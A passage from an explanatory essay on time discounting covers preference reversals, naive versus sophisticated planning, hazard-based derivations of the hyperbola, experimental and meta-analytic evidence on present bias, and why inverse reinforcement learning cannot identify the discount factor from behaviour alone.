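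Planning is harder when a process has no fixed limit on its length. In another example from Skalse and Abate, the agent can take a reward of 1 and then, with probability 0.99, face the same choice two steps later. Or it can set off for a reward of 100, which takes 29 steps to reach and ends the process. If the agent would always take the small reward in future, it does better to set off now (a discounted value of 3.33, against 3.01). If it would set off next time, it does better to take one more small reward first (about 4.1, against 3.33). If it always made the same choice, it would therefore prefer the other one, so a sophisticated agent that uses the same rule at every visit has to randomise.

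A sophisticated policy in this example need not involve chance, although Skalse and Abate conclude that it must. An agent that counts its visits could plan to set off on every 34th visit. On that visit, the next planned departure is so far away that setting off is slightly better than another round of small rewards. On every other visit, the next planned departure is near enough to wait for. Lattimore and Hutter's existence theorem guarantees a sophisticated policy without randomness in any environment where distant rewards eventually contribute almost nothing, as they do here.

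Foresight also helps the agent from the previous section that counts only the present step and the next, and so never collects a slowly growing reward. A sophisticated version knows it cannot rely on collecting later, so it collects within two steps. Two policies again do this, yielding 1/2 and 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter note that theorists have paid surprisingly little attention to how an agent should choose between them, and see this as another reason to give artificial agents time-consistent discount functions.

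### When foresight helps and when it hurts

Procrastination is the most familiar effect of present bias. Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* repeats an example from O'Donoghue and Rabin. In February, most people would rather spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April. When 1 April comes, they are inclined to put it off. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting with δ = 1, anyone with β below 7/8 changes their preference in this way.

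Whether foreseeing such lapses helps depends on whether the activity brings an immediate sacrifice or an immediate reward. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1997), in *Doing It Now or Later*, study people who must do something exactly once. In an example that *Getting Rational Now or Later* retells, a cinema shows a mediocre film (worth 3) this Saturday, then a good one (5), a great one (8) and the best one (13) on the next three Saturdays. Someone has to write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. Suppose that β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

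On the first Saturday, a naive person compares missing a film worth 3 now with missing one worth 5 next week, which counts for only 2.5, and puts the report off. They do the same on the second Saturday (5 against 4) and the third (8 against 6.5), so they write the report on the last Saturday and miss the best film. A sophisticated person knows that they would put it off on the third Saturday. On the second, they therefore compare missing the film worth 5 with missing the one worth 13, which counts for 6.5, and write the report then.

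Now suppose the same person has a ticket for just one of the four films. If they are naive, they wait until the third Saturday and then see the film worth 8, which beats half of 13. If they are sophisticated, they foresee this, so on the second Saturday they would see the film worth 5, which beats half of 8. They foresee that too, so on the first Saturday they see the film worth 3, which beats half of 5.

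| | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must miss one film | Misses the 3 | Misses the 13 | Misses the 5 |
| Can see only one film | Sees the 13 | Sees the 8 | Sees the 3 |

Foresight reduces procrastination because a sophisticated person realises what delay will lead to. But it makes premature indulgence worse because they also realise their later self will not hold out for the best reward, so waiting is worth less. Living Economics applies the same reasoning to addiction, arguing that someone who is sure they will eventually become addicted may see no point in abstaining today.

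O'Donoghue and Rabin also find that a small present bias can severely harm only naive people when costs are immediate, and only sophisticated people when rewards are immediate. Suppose β is 0.9 and a task becomes 10% more costly each week for twenty weeks. Every week, next week's cost counts for 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 of this week's, so a naive person keeps putting the task off until it has 6.7 times its original cost. A sophisticated person puts it off by one week at most, because the cost two weeks later counts for 0.9 × 1.21 = 1.09 of this week's.

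If a reward grows by 10% a week instead, the sophisticated person does worse than the naive one. The naive person collects it one week before the end. The sophisticated person knows that they would do the same if they waited that long, so they would collect a week before that, and by the same reasoning a week earlier still. They therefore collect it in the first week and lose 85% of what they could have had.

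### Deriving the hyperbola from exponential discounting

A hyperbolic discount function can arise from risk, but a known, constant risk of losing the reward leads to exponential discounting. If λ is the hazard rate, or risk per unit of time, the reward survives for t steps with probability e^(−λt), so the discount factor is γ = e^(−λ).

In 1998 Peter Sozou considered an agent that knows the hazard rate is constant but does not know how high it is. Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which has the density (1/k) × e^(−λ/k). The reward's average chance of survival is then

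∫ (1/k) × e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt),

where the integral runs over all hazard rates from 0 upwards. The hyperbolic rate k is therefore the hazard rate that the agent expects on average. The curve flattens because rewards under a high hazard mostly disappear early, so any that last a long time are probably under a low hazard and likely to last longer. Other beliefs lead to other curves. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, list the case in which all hazard rates between 0 and k are equally likely, where the weight is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt).

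The hyperbola can also arise without any risk, from several exponential discounters within one agent. If their discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight they give to a reward t steps away is

∫ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t),

which is the hyperbola with k = 1. For other values of k, one gives each discount factor a weight proportional to γ^(1/k − 1). Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a learning model from many "micro-agents", each with its own discount factor, and the model as a whole discounted hyperbolically. Each micro-agent on its own would be consistent. The combination changes its mind because the impatient members give almost no weight to either of two distant rewards, which leaves the decision to the patient ones, but have a strong preference once the smaller reward is near.

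Fedus and colleagues turned this into a method for artificial agents. The usual formula for Q-values fails if the discount function isn't exponential, so their agent learns a separate set of Q-values for each of several discount factors and takes a weighted sum of them.

They tested it on a choice between paths, where path number i is i² steps long and ends in a reward of i. In each run, the agent faced a constant but unknown risk of dying at each step. With the right beliefs about that risk, the hyperbolic value estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, against at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount factor. The advantage almost disappeared when the risk was drawn from a uniform distribution instead of an exponential one, with an error of 0.235 against 0.266 for the best single discount factor.

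The method also improved on a standard agent in 14 of 19 Atari games, but hyperbolic discounting does not seem to have been the reason. An agent that learned Q-values for many discount factors but acted on those for only one did about as well. The path experiment involves a single decision at the start, so the agent never has a chance to abandon its plan.

### Whether an unknown hazard makes the reversal rational

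Sozou's derivation justifies the weights 1/(1+kt) as sensible caution when the agent first considers its options, but it doesn't justify changing plans later, because surviving a wait is evidence that the hazard is low.

After τ steps without a loss, an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule still has an exponential distribution over hazard rates, but the mean has fallen from k to k/(1+kτ). At k = 1, the rewards of 2 and 10 from the earlier example are worth 0.67 and 0.83 when they are two and eleven steps away. After one step without a loss, the expected hazard has fallen to 1/2, so the 2 is worth 2/1.5 = 1.33 and the 10 is worth 10/6 = 1.67. The larger reward is still worth 1.25 times as much as the smaller one, so the agent carries out its plan. It would switch to the smaller reward only if it went back to k = 1, ignoring what it learned from surviving that step.

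*Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy, 2005) proves a general version of this. An agent that updates its beliefs about survival keeps its plans if and only if its pure time preference (its discounting apart from risk) is exponential, whatever the pattern of risk. Halevy concludes that Sozou's agent is consistent over time, even though it is less impatient about distant delays than about near ones.

Dasgupta and Maskin argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of a reversal. As 1 April approaches and nobody has repealed the tax laws, the expected hazard falls, so people should be even more determined not to postpone their tax returns. The calculation above supports only the weaker conclusion that their ranking of the two dates stays the same. The original comparison was already conditional on the task still being there on 1 April, since otherwise the choice would not matter.

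The gym example gives the same result. Suppose the hyperbolic weights reflect an unknown risk that the gym will close. A member who has paid and finds the gym still open expects a hazard of 1/2, so the benefit is worth 30/1.5 = 20. That exceeds the effort of 16, so the member exercises, as the resolute agent does. Fedus and colleagues prove that a policy's hyperbolic value without risk equals its undiscounted value under Sozou's unknown hazard. Both are values at the start, so the best response to an unknown hazard is the resolute policy, not the naive or sophisticated one.

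If each step brought a new hazard from the same distribution, the agent would learn nothing about later hazards from surviving. But the average risk would also be the same at every step, so the agent should discount exponentially. The agent made of micro-agents has no evidence from survival to ignore. Its preferences reverse because each micro-agent keeps the same vote at every step. If each micro-agent's vote shrank by its own discount factor as time passed, the combined agent would be consistent too.

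Dasgupta and Maskin trace the confusion to two meanings of "hyperbolic discounting". Some writers use it for a comparison between two problems that a person considers on the same day, one with short delays and one with long delays. Others use it for a change of mind about a single problem as time passes. Sozou explains the first, and an experiment tests only the first if people make all their choices on one day.

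One explanation of the change of mind relies on uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Suppose a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush, whose fruit is worth 10 and is due to ripen on day 5, or a blackberry bush, whose fruit is worth 16 and is due to ripen on day 15. Each crop has a 5% chance of ripening on any given earlier day, and crows may strip either bush at a hazard rate of 0.1 a day. At the start, the blackberries have an expected value of 7.1 and the raspberries 6.5, so the bird watches the blackberries. If neither crop has ripened by day 4, the expected values are 8.3 for the blackberries and 9.1 for the raspberries, so the bird should switch. Much of the blackberries' initial expected value came from the chance that they would ripen early, and four days on which that could have happened have passed.

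This reversal is rational, and the bird would not want to prevent it in advance. It is also not time inconsistency in the strict sense, because the bird has learned something by waiting. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that animals evolved an urge to switch because rewards in their usual surroundings often come early. The same urge would mislead an animal or a person when rewards arrive exactly on schedule, producing real inconsistency.

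## Evidence on how people discount delayed rewards

Psychologists first recorded preference reversals in animals. In 1981, George Ainslie and Richard Herrnstein let pigeons choose between a small amount of grain and a larger amount that came a few seconds later. The birds took the small amount when it was nearly immediate but switched to the larger one when the experimenters added the same delay to both. An exponential discounter would have made the same choice in both cases.

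James Mazur measured the shape of the curve in 1987, also with pigeons. Each bird chose between 2 seconds of access to grain after a fixed delay D and 6 seconds of access after an adjustable delay A. The adjustable delay grew when the bird kept choosing the larger meal and shrank when it kept choosing the smaller one, until the bird chose both about equally often. Researchers call this an indifference point, because the two options then have the same value to the animal. If a meal's value is proportional to its length, a hyperbolic discounter is indifferent when

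2/(1 + kD) = 6/(1 + kA), and so A = 3D + 2/k.

An exponential discounter is indifferent when 2γ^D = 6γ^A, so A = D + ln 3 / ln(1/γ). Adding one second to the fixed delay D should therefore add one second to the adjustable delay A under exponential discounting, compared with three seconds under hyperbolic discounting. In Mazur's experiment with pigeons, it added more than one second.

Many later animal studies use a simpler task, which *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* describes. A rat might learn that one lever gives a food pellet immediately and another gives two pellets after 3 seconds, and then choose between them. In *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Nucleus Accumbens Core Affects Trait Impulsivity*, rats chose between one pellet now and four later, with a delay that lengthened every 12 trials. The researchers fitted a hyperbola to the percentage of choices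 for the larger reward. That percentage also depends on α, the precision of choice. A rat with a low α shifts only gradually from the large reward to the small one as the delay grows, whatever its k.

Pigeons also put off work. *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination* describes a later experiment by Mazur in which birds could make 5 pecks after 6 seconds or a larger number after 20 seconds. They accepted up to 30 pecks in exchange for the delay. This is more than the standard hyperbola allows if every peck is equally unpleasant. The hyperbola gives work after a delay of t seconds a weight of 1/(1+kt). However large k is, the weight at 20 seconds is at least 6/20 of the weight at 6 seconds, so a bird should accept at most 16 pecks. Either the discount function has some other shape or 30 pecks are less than six times as unpleasant as 5.

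People reverse their preferences much as pigeons do. Ainslie and Haendel reported in 1983 that many people would rather have $50 now than $100 in six months, but would not choose $50 in three months over $100 in nine. Some people still chose the $50 at three months, but switched to the $100 when the delays became 12 and 18 months. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting cannot explain this second switch, because neither payment is immediate in either choice. Green, Fristoe and Myerson found reversals in choices between hypothetical sums of money in 1994. A year later, Kirby and Herrnstein reported that 34 of their 36 participants switched from a larger, later reward to a smaller, earlier one as the delays to both became shorter.

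### From answers to a discount curve

In 1981, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need later to be as satisfied as with $15 now. Typical answers were $30 after three months, $60 after one year and $100 after three years. These answers imply annual discount rates of 277%, 139% and 63%, calculated as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later sum to $15, divided by the number of years.

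If the value of money is proportional to its amount, each answer also gives a point on the discount function. For example, if a delayed $30 is worth $15 now, the weight at that delay is 0.5. An exponential discounter's answers would all imply the same γ, and a hyperbolic discounter's would all imply the same k.

| Delay | Typical answer | Weight | Implied γ per month | Implied k per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
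| 3 months | $30 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| 1 year | $60 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 3 years | $100 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.16 |

Neither γ nor k is constant here, so we compare how closely each curve can fit the data. The usual method is least squares, which picks the value of γ or k that minimises the sum of the squared errors. For Thaler's three points, the best hyperbola has k = 0.29 and typically misses by 0.04, while the best exponential has γ = 0.85 and typically misses by 0.12. The exponential predicts that people would ask for about $6,000 after three years, and the hyperbola predicts about $170. They asked for $100, so the true curve flattens even faster than the hyperbola.

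This comparison is fair because each curve has one adjustable number. A formula with two, such as the quasi-hyperbolic one, can fit the data more easily, so researchers either penalise it for the extra number or test it on choices they did not use to fit it.

Averaging across people can also produce a hyperbolic discount curve when no individual discounts hyperbolically. Suppose one person has a yearly γ of 0.5 and another has 0.9. Their average weight falls by 30% over the first year but by only 12% between the fifth year and the sixth, for the same reason as with the micro-agents in the previous section. Fitting a curve to each person separately is therefore safer.

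Diminishing returns to money also complicate these estimates, because fairly patient people may still ask for a large later sum if $200 is worth less than twice as much to them as $100. Someone whose utility is the square root of the amount, and who is indifferent between $81 now and $100 in a year, has a discount factor of 0.9, not the 0.81 implied by the dollar amounts. But diminishing returns of this kind cannot explain why Thaler's rates decline. Square-root utility halves all three, to 139%, 69% and 32%, and any other power of the amount would also multiply all three by the same factor.

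Most experiments now use a price list. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a typical one. Every row offers a choice between $6 in one week and a smaller or larger amount x now, with x rising from $3 to $7 down the list. The row where a person switches to the immediate payment shows roughly what the later $6 is worth to them, and the implied annual rate is (6/x)^52 − 1. Switching at $6.00 implies a rate of zero, switching one row earlier, at $5.75, implies 814%, and switching at $5.50 implies more than 9,000%. Over short delays, a 25-cent difference in the switching point can therefore change the implied rate greatly. Present bias is measured by comparing this switching point with the one on a matching list where both payments are delayed.

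### Discounting in 61 countries

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, surveyed 13,629 people in 61 countries, which together have about 76% of the world's population. Participants in the United States first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Those who took the $500 were then offered $600 in a year and, if they still refused, $750. Those who chose to wait were offered $510 and then $505. In other countries the sums were a similar share of monthly household income. Other questions covered larger sums, paying money instead of receiving it, and different dates.

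The average score was 10.3 on a scale from 0 (always patient) to 19 (always impatient). National averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but differences between countries explained no more than 20% of the variation in scores.

Ruggeri and colleagues counted a reversal when someone preferred $500 now to $550 in 12 months, but $550 in 24 months to $500 in 12. They also looked for four other departures from standard discounting, such as discounting gains more than losses. They found at least one of the five in 54% of participants. The difference between gains and losses was the most common, at 40%, so fewer than 40% showed a reversal. That is far below the 34 out of 36 in Kirby and Herrnstein's experiment, but a survey with a few fixed offers will miss many people who would reverse at other amounts. It also cannot detect a reversal in someone who takes the earlier payment every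 time.

Inflation is one reason these scores are hard to read as patience. With prices rising by 50% a year, $550 in a year buys what $367 buys now, so even a very patient person should take $500 now. Ruggeri and colleagues did find more discounting where inflation was high. They also found fewer reversals there, probably because more people always chose the earlier money.

The choices in this survey were hypothetical, but that may matter less than it seems. In *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021) pooled estimates from 62 papers and found that β did not depend significantly on whether people's choices had real consequences.

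### Why choices about money can mislead

Discount functions describe how people value experiences at different times, but in most experiments people choose when to receive money. They may save $50 they receive today, or borrow today against $50 they expect next month, so the payment date may not be when they spend the money. A person who could borrow and save freely would take whichever payment was worth more at the market interest rate, so their choices would depend on that rate and not on their patience.

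Later payments can also involve more trouble and less certainty. Suppose someone who does not discount at all wants an extra $5 for the trouble of collecting any later payment. They would ask for $20 instead of $15 now, whether the wait was three months or a year. The implied annual rates are 115% and 29%, so the trouble alone makes the discount rate seem to decline as the delay grows.

Andreoni and Sprenger (2012), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Convex Budgets*, introduced a method that deals with some of these problems. Participants divide a budget between an earlier and a later date, and the experimenter varies the interest they earn by waiting. Someone who valued every extra dollar equally would put everything on one date, so the way people spread their money shows how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as the amount grows. To make payments on the two dates equally convenient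 and trustworthy, Andreoni and Sprenger paid part of the participation fee on each date and gave everyone the researcher's business card. They estimated much lower annual discount rates than earlier studies had, and they found no present bias.

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) applied the method to work as well as money. Participants divided tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and then again when the earlier date arrived. People can't save or borrow effort, so they experience the unpleasantness on the day they do the work. The estimates of β were about 0.89 for effort and 0.97 for money.

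Defenders of the money experiments reply that the earlier payment in many of the new studies was not immediate. In Kenya, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020), in *How soon is now?*, sent money to the phones of 494 participants. They estimated β at 0.90 to 0.92 when the money arrived directly after the session, but found no present bias when it arrived at the end of the same day. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, likewise found more present bias across studies when participants received the "immediate" payment by the end of the experiment. However, *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (2026), a thesis that covers more methods, associates delivery on a different day with a lower β, and so more present bias, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

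People do spend some money as soon as they get it. Ruggeri and colleagues examined spending by 15,568 Americans who received pandemic relief payments in 2020. Immediately after being paid, people on lower incomes spent more than 23 times their usual amount, and people on middle and higher incomes spent about 10 times theirs. How people spend a large payment in an emergency is a poor guide to how they spend $20 from a laboratory, but it suggests that the date of payment matters at least somewhat.

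Risk may make people look more or less present-biased than they are. An immediate payment is certain and a later one may not come, so people may choose the immediate payment for its certainty. Andreoni and Sprenger designed a companion experiment to test whether risk explains apparent present bias. Reddinger (2025) found that uncertainty can also hide present bias. Workers decided twice how to divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, first two days ahead and again just before starting. They showed far more present bias when their decision was certain to take effect. Many experiments carry out only one randomly chosen decision, so they may underestimate how tempting an immediate and certain reward is.

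### How a question divides time

In most of these experiments, a longer delay also means a longer interval between the two payments. Daniel Read (2001) separated the effect of delay from that of interval length by dividing one long interval into shorter ones. For any discount function, the weight over two years should equal the weight over the first year multiplied by the weight over the second. Read found that people discount more in total when they consider the shorter intervals separately, a pattern called subadditivity.

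Suppose someone values $100 in one year at $80 now, and $100 in two years at $80 in one year. They discount both years equally, so they should value $100 in two years at $64 now, but they say $70. A researcher who asks only about delays from today finds an annual discount factor of 0.80 over one year and 0.84 over two, and may wrongly conclude that this person becomes more patient about distant delays.

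This person also has no reason to reverse a preference, since they treat intervals of equal length the same way, whenever they begin. In three experiments, Read found strong subadditivity and no decline in impatience from earlier to later intervals of equal length. Subadditivity can't explain the reversals in pigeons and people, where the interval between the rewards stays fixed, but it could explain much of the decline in Thaler's discount rates.

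Only 10.7% of participants in the 61-country survey showed subadditivity, although Ruggeri and colleagues applied a stricter criterion to it than to the other patterns.

### Mistakes that look like hyperbolic discounting

In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) tested whether people could give hyperbolic answers simply because the calculations are hard. They offered participants a choice between a sum of money and a larger sum "shrunk" by 4% several times, with either option paid immediately. For example, $42 shrunk 12 times is worth $25.73. Nobody had to wait, so impatience could not affect the answers, and anyone who departed from the exponential formula lost money.

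The 500 participants still gave hyperbolic answers. They undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times. The implied annual discount fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay in ordinary questions about time, and by 4.8 points for every 12 extra rounds of shrinking in the questions without delay. Enke and colleagues fitted the quasi-hyperbolic model to the answers without delay and obtained β = 0.85. In an ordinary experiment, economists would have taken this as strong evidence of present bias.

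One possible reason is that people who are unsure of an answer stay too close to the middle of the scale. For someone who discounts exponentially at 4% a month, a payment keeps 96% of its value after one month and 3% after seven years. If they move both answers halfway towards 50%, they will say 73% and 27%. Those answers imply a monthly discount factor of 0.73 for the short delay and 0.98 for the long one, which makes their discounting look very hyperbolic.

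That people make such mistakes without delays does not prove that they make the same ones with delays. Enke and colleagues provide three further kinds of evidence that they do:

- People who made larger errors in the questions without delay also tended to discount more in the matching questions about time, with a correlation of 0.34.
- In an experiment with 645 other people, discount rates declined only a tenth as much in answers that participants were sure of and gave consistently.
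- Rewriting $40 as "(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12", or describing the dates in a similar way, and setting a time limit made answers more hyperbolic.

Enke and colleagues conclude that valuation errors cause at least 90% of the decline in discount rates, which is probably too precise. People may be unsure of an answer because they feel torn between having money now and having more later, in which case their time preferences partly cause their uncertainty. A correlation of 0.34 also leaves most of the variation between people unexplained. When Enke and colleagues fitted β to the answers people were sure of, they still got 0.87, though mixing people with different discount factors could have lowered this estimate.

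The same experiments are good evidence that some present bias is real. When the researchers moved both payments four or six months into the future, the implied annual discount fell by 4.2 percentage points, whereas the equivalent change in the questions without delay raised it by 3.8 points. Moving both payments by the same amount doesn't change the interval between them, so a tendency to underreact to the interval's length affects both answers equally. The effect of moving both payments was no stronger in people who doubted their answers, but it was much smaller than the curvature of the discount function suggested.

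### Answers on one day and changes of mind

A hyperbolic-looking discount curve measured on a single day does not show that someone will abandon a plan. Suppose a person is short of cash until payday next week. They take $50 now over $55 in a week, but prefer $55 in five weeks to $50 in four. Four weeks later they have been paid and still prefer to wait for the $55. Conversely, someone who chooses the $55 at both delays today may face an unexpected bill in four weeks and take the $50.

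Yoram Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) makes the distinction exact with three properties. Stationarity means that, on a given day, adding the same delay to two rewards does not change how a person ranks them. Time invariance means that the person would give the same answer to the same question on any other day. Time consistency means that their ranking of two dated rewards does not change as the dates approach. Any two of these properties imply the third. Halevy questioned people twice, some weeks apart, and about half of those whose choices were inconsistent over time had stationary preferences, so present bias cannot explain their changes of mind.

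Optimism may explain some inconsistent choices about effort. Matthew Gibson compared models of inconsistent effort by giving people information about their own past choices. The results ruled out present bias as the only cause and were consistent with people expecting too much of themselves. Such people see no need for a binding contract, which may be why few people want one. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger asked people to divide work in advance and again on the day. Experiments like theirs observe a real change of mind, but researchers need further evidence to tell whether present bias or a mistaken forecast caused it.

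### Gym contracts, savings and work

The gym members from the first section who had monthly contracts could cancel whenever they liked, but DellaVigna and Malmendier found that an average of 2.3 months passed between their last visit and their cancellation. These members were also 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had signed up for a full year, even though they paid more for being able to cancel at any time.

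Naive present bias predicts that gym members will delay cancelling, since cancelling is a nuisance today and saves money only later. Overconfidence about future attendance explains the delay just as well, because a member who expects to return next week has no reason to cancel. The two explanations imply different things about what the member wants. Under the first, the member delays because cancelling takes effort, while under the second, the member delays because they still want to exercise.

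Many Americans also combine patience with impatience in their finances, building up wealth in houses and pension accounts while borrowing on credit cards at high interest. Laibson, Repetto and Tobacman argued in 1998 that quasi-hyperbolic discounting could explain such behaviour, and in 2007 they estimated a model of saving over a lifetime. They estimated an annual discount rate of 40% in the short run and 4.3% in the long run, and rejected a constant rate in almost every version of the model. These decisions concern most of what a household consumes, unlike laboratory choices between small payments. But the estimates depend on how well the model describes income risk, family needs and limits on borrowing.

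People sometimes accept restrictions on their own later choices, as a sophisticated agent would. In one field experiment, employers offered piece-rate workers a contract that paid less than their usual one if they missed a target and the same if they reached it. Some workers chose it, and their output rose by about 6%, as much as if their piece rate had risen by 18%. A consistent worker who could predict their own effort would gain nothing from such a contract.

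### Pooled estimates of present bias

Researchers have tried to settle the size of β with meta-analyses, but the average estimate depends a good deal on which studies they include and how they correct for missing results.

Authors and journals may be more willing to report evidence of present bias than a failure to find it. Imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the true value, but if those above it tend to go unreported, the reported estimates will be too low on average. Cheung and colleagues (2021) found that estimates of β for money fell by about 0.16 for every increase of 0.1 in the standard error. To correct for this, they removed the estimates that made the scatter lopsided, found the centre of the rest, and added mirror images of the estimates they had removed. This raised the average from 0.82 to 0.87.

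Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, later repeated the analysis with more studies. The corrected β for money rose to 0.938 (95% confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). For other rewards, β was 0.750, and they found no sign of selective reporting.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | β for money | β for other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | 220 estimates from convex budgets | Close to 1, corrected | 0.90–0.93 for effort, corrected |
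| Cheung and colleagues, 2021 | 81 estimates from 62 papers | 0.87, corrected | 0.66 |
| Cheung and colleagues, 2025 | 86 studies | 0.94, corrected | 0.75 |
| *Present Bias in Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* | 1,050 estimates from 130 studies | 0.95–0.99 for all rewards together, corrected | |

The larger, more recent collections suggest that present bias for money is weaker than economists once assumed. For other rewards there is less evidence and the estimates vary more, partly because the rewards themselves are so varied. The 2025 analysis found that present bias is stronger for effort than for money, and stronger still for rewards that people consume.

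In the earlier tax return example, people put the work off if β is below 0.875. The 2025 estimate for money is high enough for them to do it on time, and the estimates for effort from convex budgets are just high enough. They would put it off with the estimate for other rewards.

Present bias varies between people. In the 2021 collection, 57% of the estimates for money showed present bias, 36% were statistically indistinguishable from 1 (no present bias), and 7% showed the opposite. The general adult population showed more present bias than university students did. This could explain why some studies found none, since students who turn up on time for an experiment at a top university may have unusually good self-control.

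Matousek, Havranek and Irsova, in *Individual Discount Rates*, pooled estimates of the overall discount rate instead of β. After correcting for publication bias, they put the average at 33% a year, which corresponds to a yearly γ of about 0.75 and an effective horizon of four years. That horizon is much longer than Thaler's answers over short delays would suggest. They also found evidence that people's discount rates in different domains are independent.

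### Whether each person has one discount function

If each person had a single discount function, someone with a strong present bias for money should also have one for food and effort. The evidence is mixed. Cheung, Tymula and Wang measured strong present bias for both money and food in 697 Chinese high school students from low-income families. The two measures correlated at 0.60 and predicted the students' drinking and school results. But Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found almost no correlation between present bias for money and for effort (−0.05).

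Answers to the same question aren't very stable either. When Enke and colleagues repeated a price list within a session, people changed their answer 60% of the time. Enke and colleagues note that their correlation of 0.34 between questions with and without delay is about as high as the correlation between the same people's answers to identical price lists several months apart. Some of this instability is noise in choice, which can hide a stable preference, but it still makes a single price list a poor measure of one person's k or β.

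There is good evidence that measured discount rates usually decline as delays grow, and that animals and people reverse their preferences in some settings. It is much less clear that both patterns occur because each person has a stable hyperbolic discount curve. Subadditivity and calculation errors can make measured rates decline even if preferences never reverse. People can also change their minds because of optimism or unexpected needs, without discounting hyperbolically.

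The choice of experiment therefore matters a great deal to an observer who wants to infer what someone values. Suppose δ = 1 and a gym member is indifferent between staying at home and making an effort of 16 today for a later benefit. An observer who assumes the pooled β for money would infer that the benefit is worth 17.1 to the member, while one who assumes the pooled β for other rewards would infer 21.3.

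## Why behaviour alone cannot separate discounting from reward

Suppose a student studies on 73% of evenings and plays games on the rest. The logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities is 1, so at α = 1 studying has a Q-value 1 higher than playing. The student may be myopic, with γ = 0, and find studying more pleasant than playing by 1. Or the student may have γ = 0.9 and dislike studying, which has a reward of −8 this evening but brings a benefit of 10 at the next step, when there is an exam. Playing is then worth 0 and studying is worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1, so this explanation also predicts 73%.

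The two explanations predict very different behaviour if circumstances change. For example, if the school cancelled the exam, the myopic student would still study on 73% of evenings, while the far-sighted student would study on about one in 3,000.

Many explanations lie between these two. If the later benefit is 10, studying has a Q-value of 1 whenever its immediate reward is 1 − 10γ.

| Discount factor γ | Immediate reward for studying | Benefit at the next step | Q-value of studying |
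|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −4 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.9 | −8 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.99 | −8.9 | 10 | 1 |

The later consequence may even be unpleasant. A student with γ = 0.9 who gets a reward of 10 from an evening with a good textbook, and then −10 from the exam it leads to, also studies 73% of the time. So the observer cannot tell whether the student wants what studying leads to.

### Why every discount factor fits

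Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values in the same state. If every action in a state became worth 5 more, exp(α × Q-value) would grow by the same factor for each action, and the probabilities would not change. An observer who knows the probability π(a|s) of each action a in state s can therefore work out the Q-values only up to an unknown number V(s), which is the same for every action in that state:

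Q(s, a) = (1/α) log π(a|s) + V(s).

Subtracting γ times the expected value of the next state leaves the reward:

reward(s, a) = (1/α) log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × E[V(next state)],

where E stands for the expected value after taking action a in state s. The observer can choose any γ from 0 up to (but not including) 1 and any function V, and the resulting reward function will reproduce the behaviour exactly.

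This works only if V(s) is the value the agent would give to state s. In the hidden-reasons account of noisy choice, that value is (1/α) times the logarithm of the sum of exp(α × Q-value) over all actions. Substituting the Q-values above gives V(s), because the probabilities add to 1. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that the agent could not give the states any other values, so each choice of γ and V yields exactly one reward function. In the mistakes account, the value of a state is its highest Q-value, and the formula works if we first divide π(a|s) by the probability of the most likely action in that state.

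The logarithms of the student's probabilities are −0.31 for studying and −1.31 for playing. Take γ = 0.9, and let V be 1.31 for the evening, 10 for being prepared the next day and 0 for being unprepared. The formula gives −0.31 + 1.31 − 9 = −8 for studying and −1.31 + 1.31 − 0 = 0 for playing, which is the far-sighted explanation. With γ = 0 and the same V, it gives 1 for studying and 0 for playing, which is the myopic explanation.

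Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With ten states and four actions, there are 40 unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour gives only three independent numbers per state, or 30 in all. The ten missing numbers are the values V(s), and γ is an eleventh unknown.

If V is 0 everywhere, the formula gives the reward from the first section, which is the logarithm of the choice probability when α = 1. γ drops out, so this reward function fits every discount factor. Every state has the same value, so an agent with these rewards has no reason to care where its actions lead. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods tacitly assume a constant V and so treat the person as myopic. But Rawat and Rust describe one method, maximum causal entropy IRL, that allows for planning ahead.

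An observer learns even less from someone who always makes the same choice. If the student studied every evening, the observer would know only that studying is worth at least as much as playing, but not how much more. A reward function that gives every action the same value would also fit, because it makes every policy optimal.

Econometricians have known about the problem for decades. Rawat and Rust credit several works, including Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), with showing that behaviour does not determine the discount factor, the rewards and the person's beliefs about the results of their actions unless the researcher restricts them. Beliefs are another possible explanation for the student's behaviour. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −8 for studying, studying is also worth 1 if the student expects a benefit of 20 with probability 1/2.

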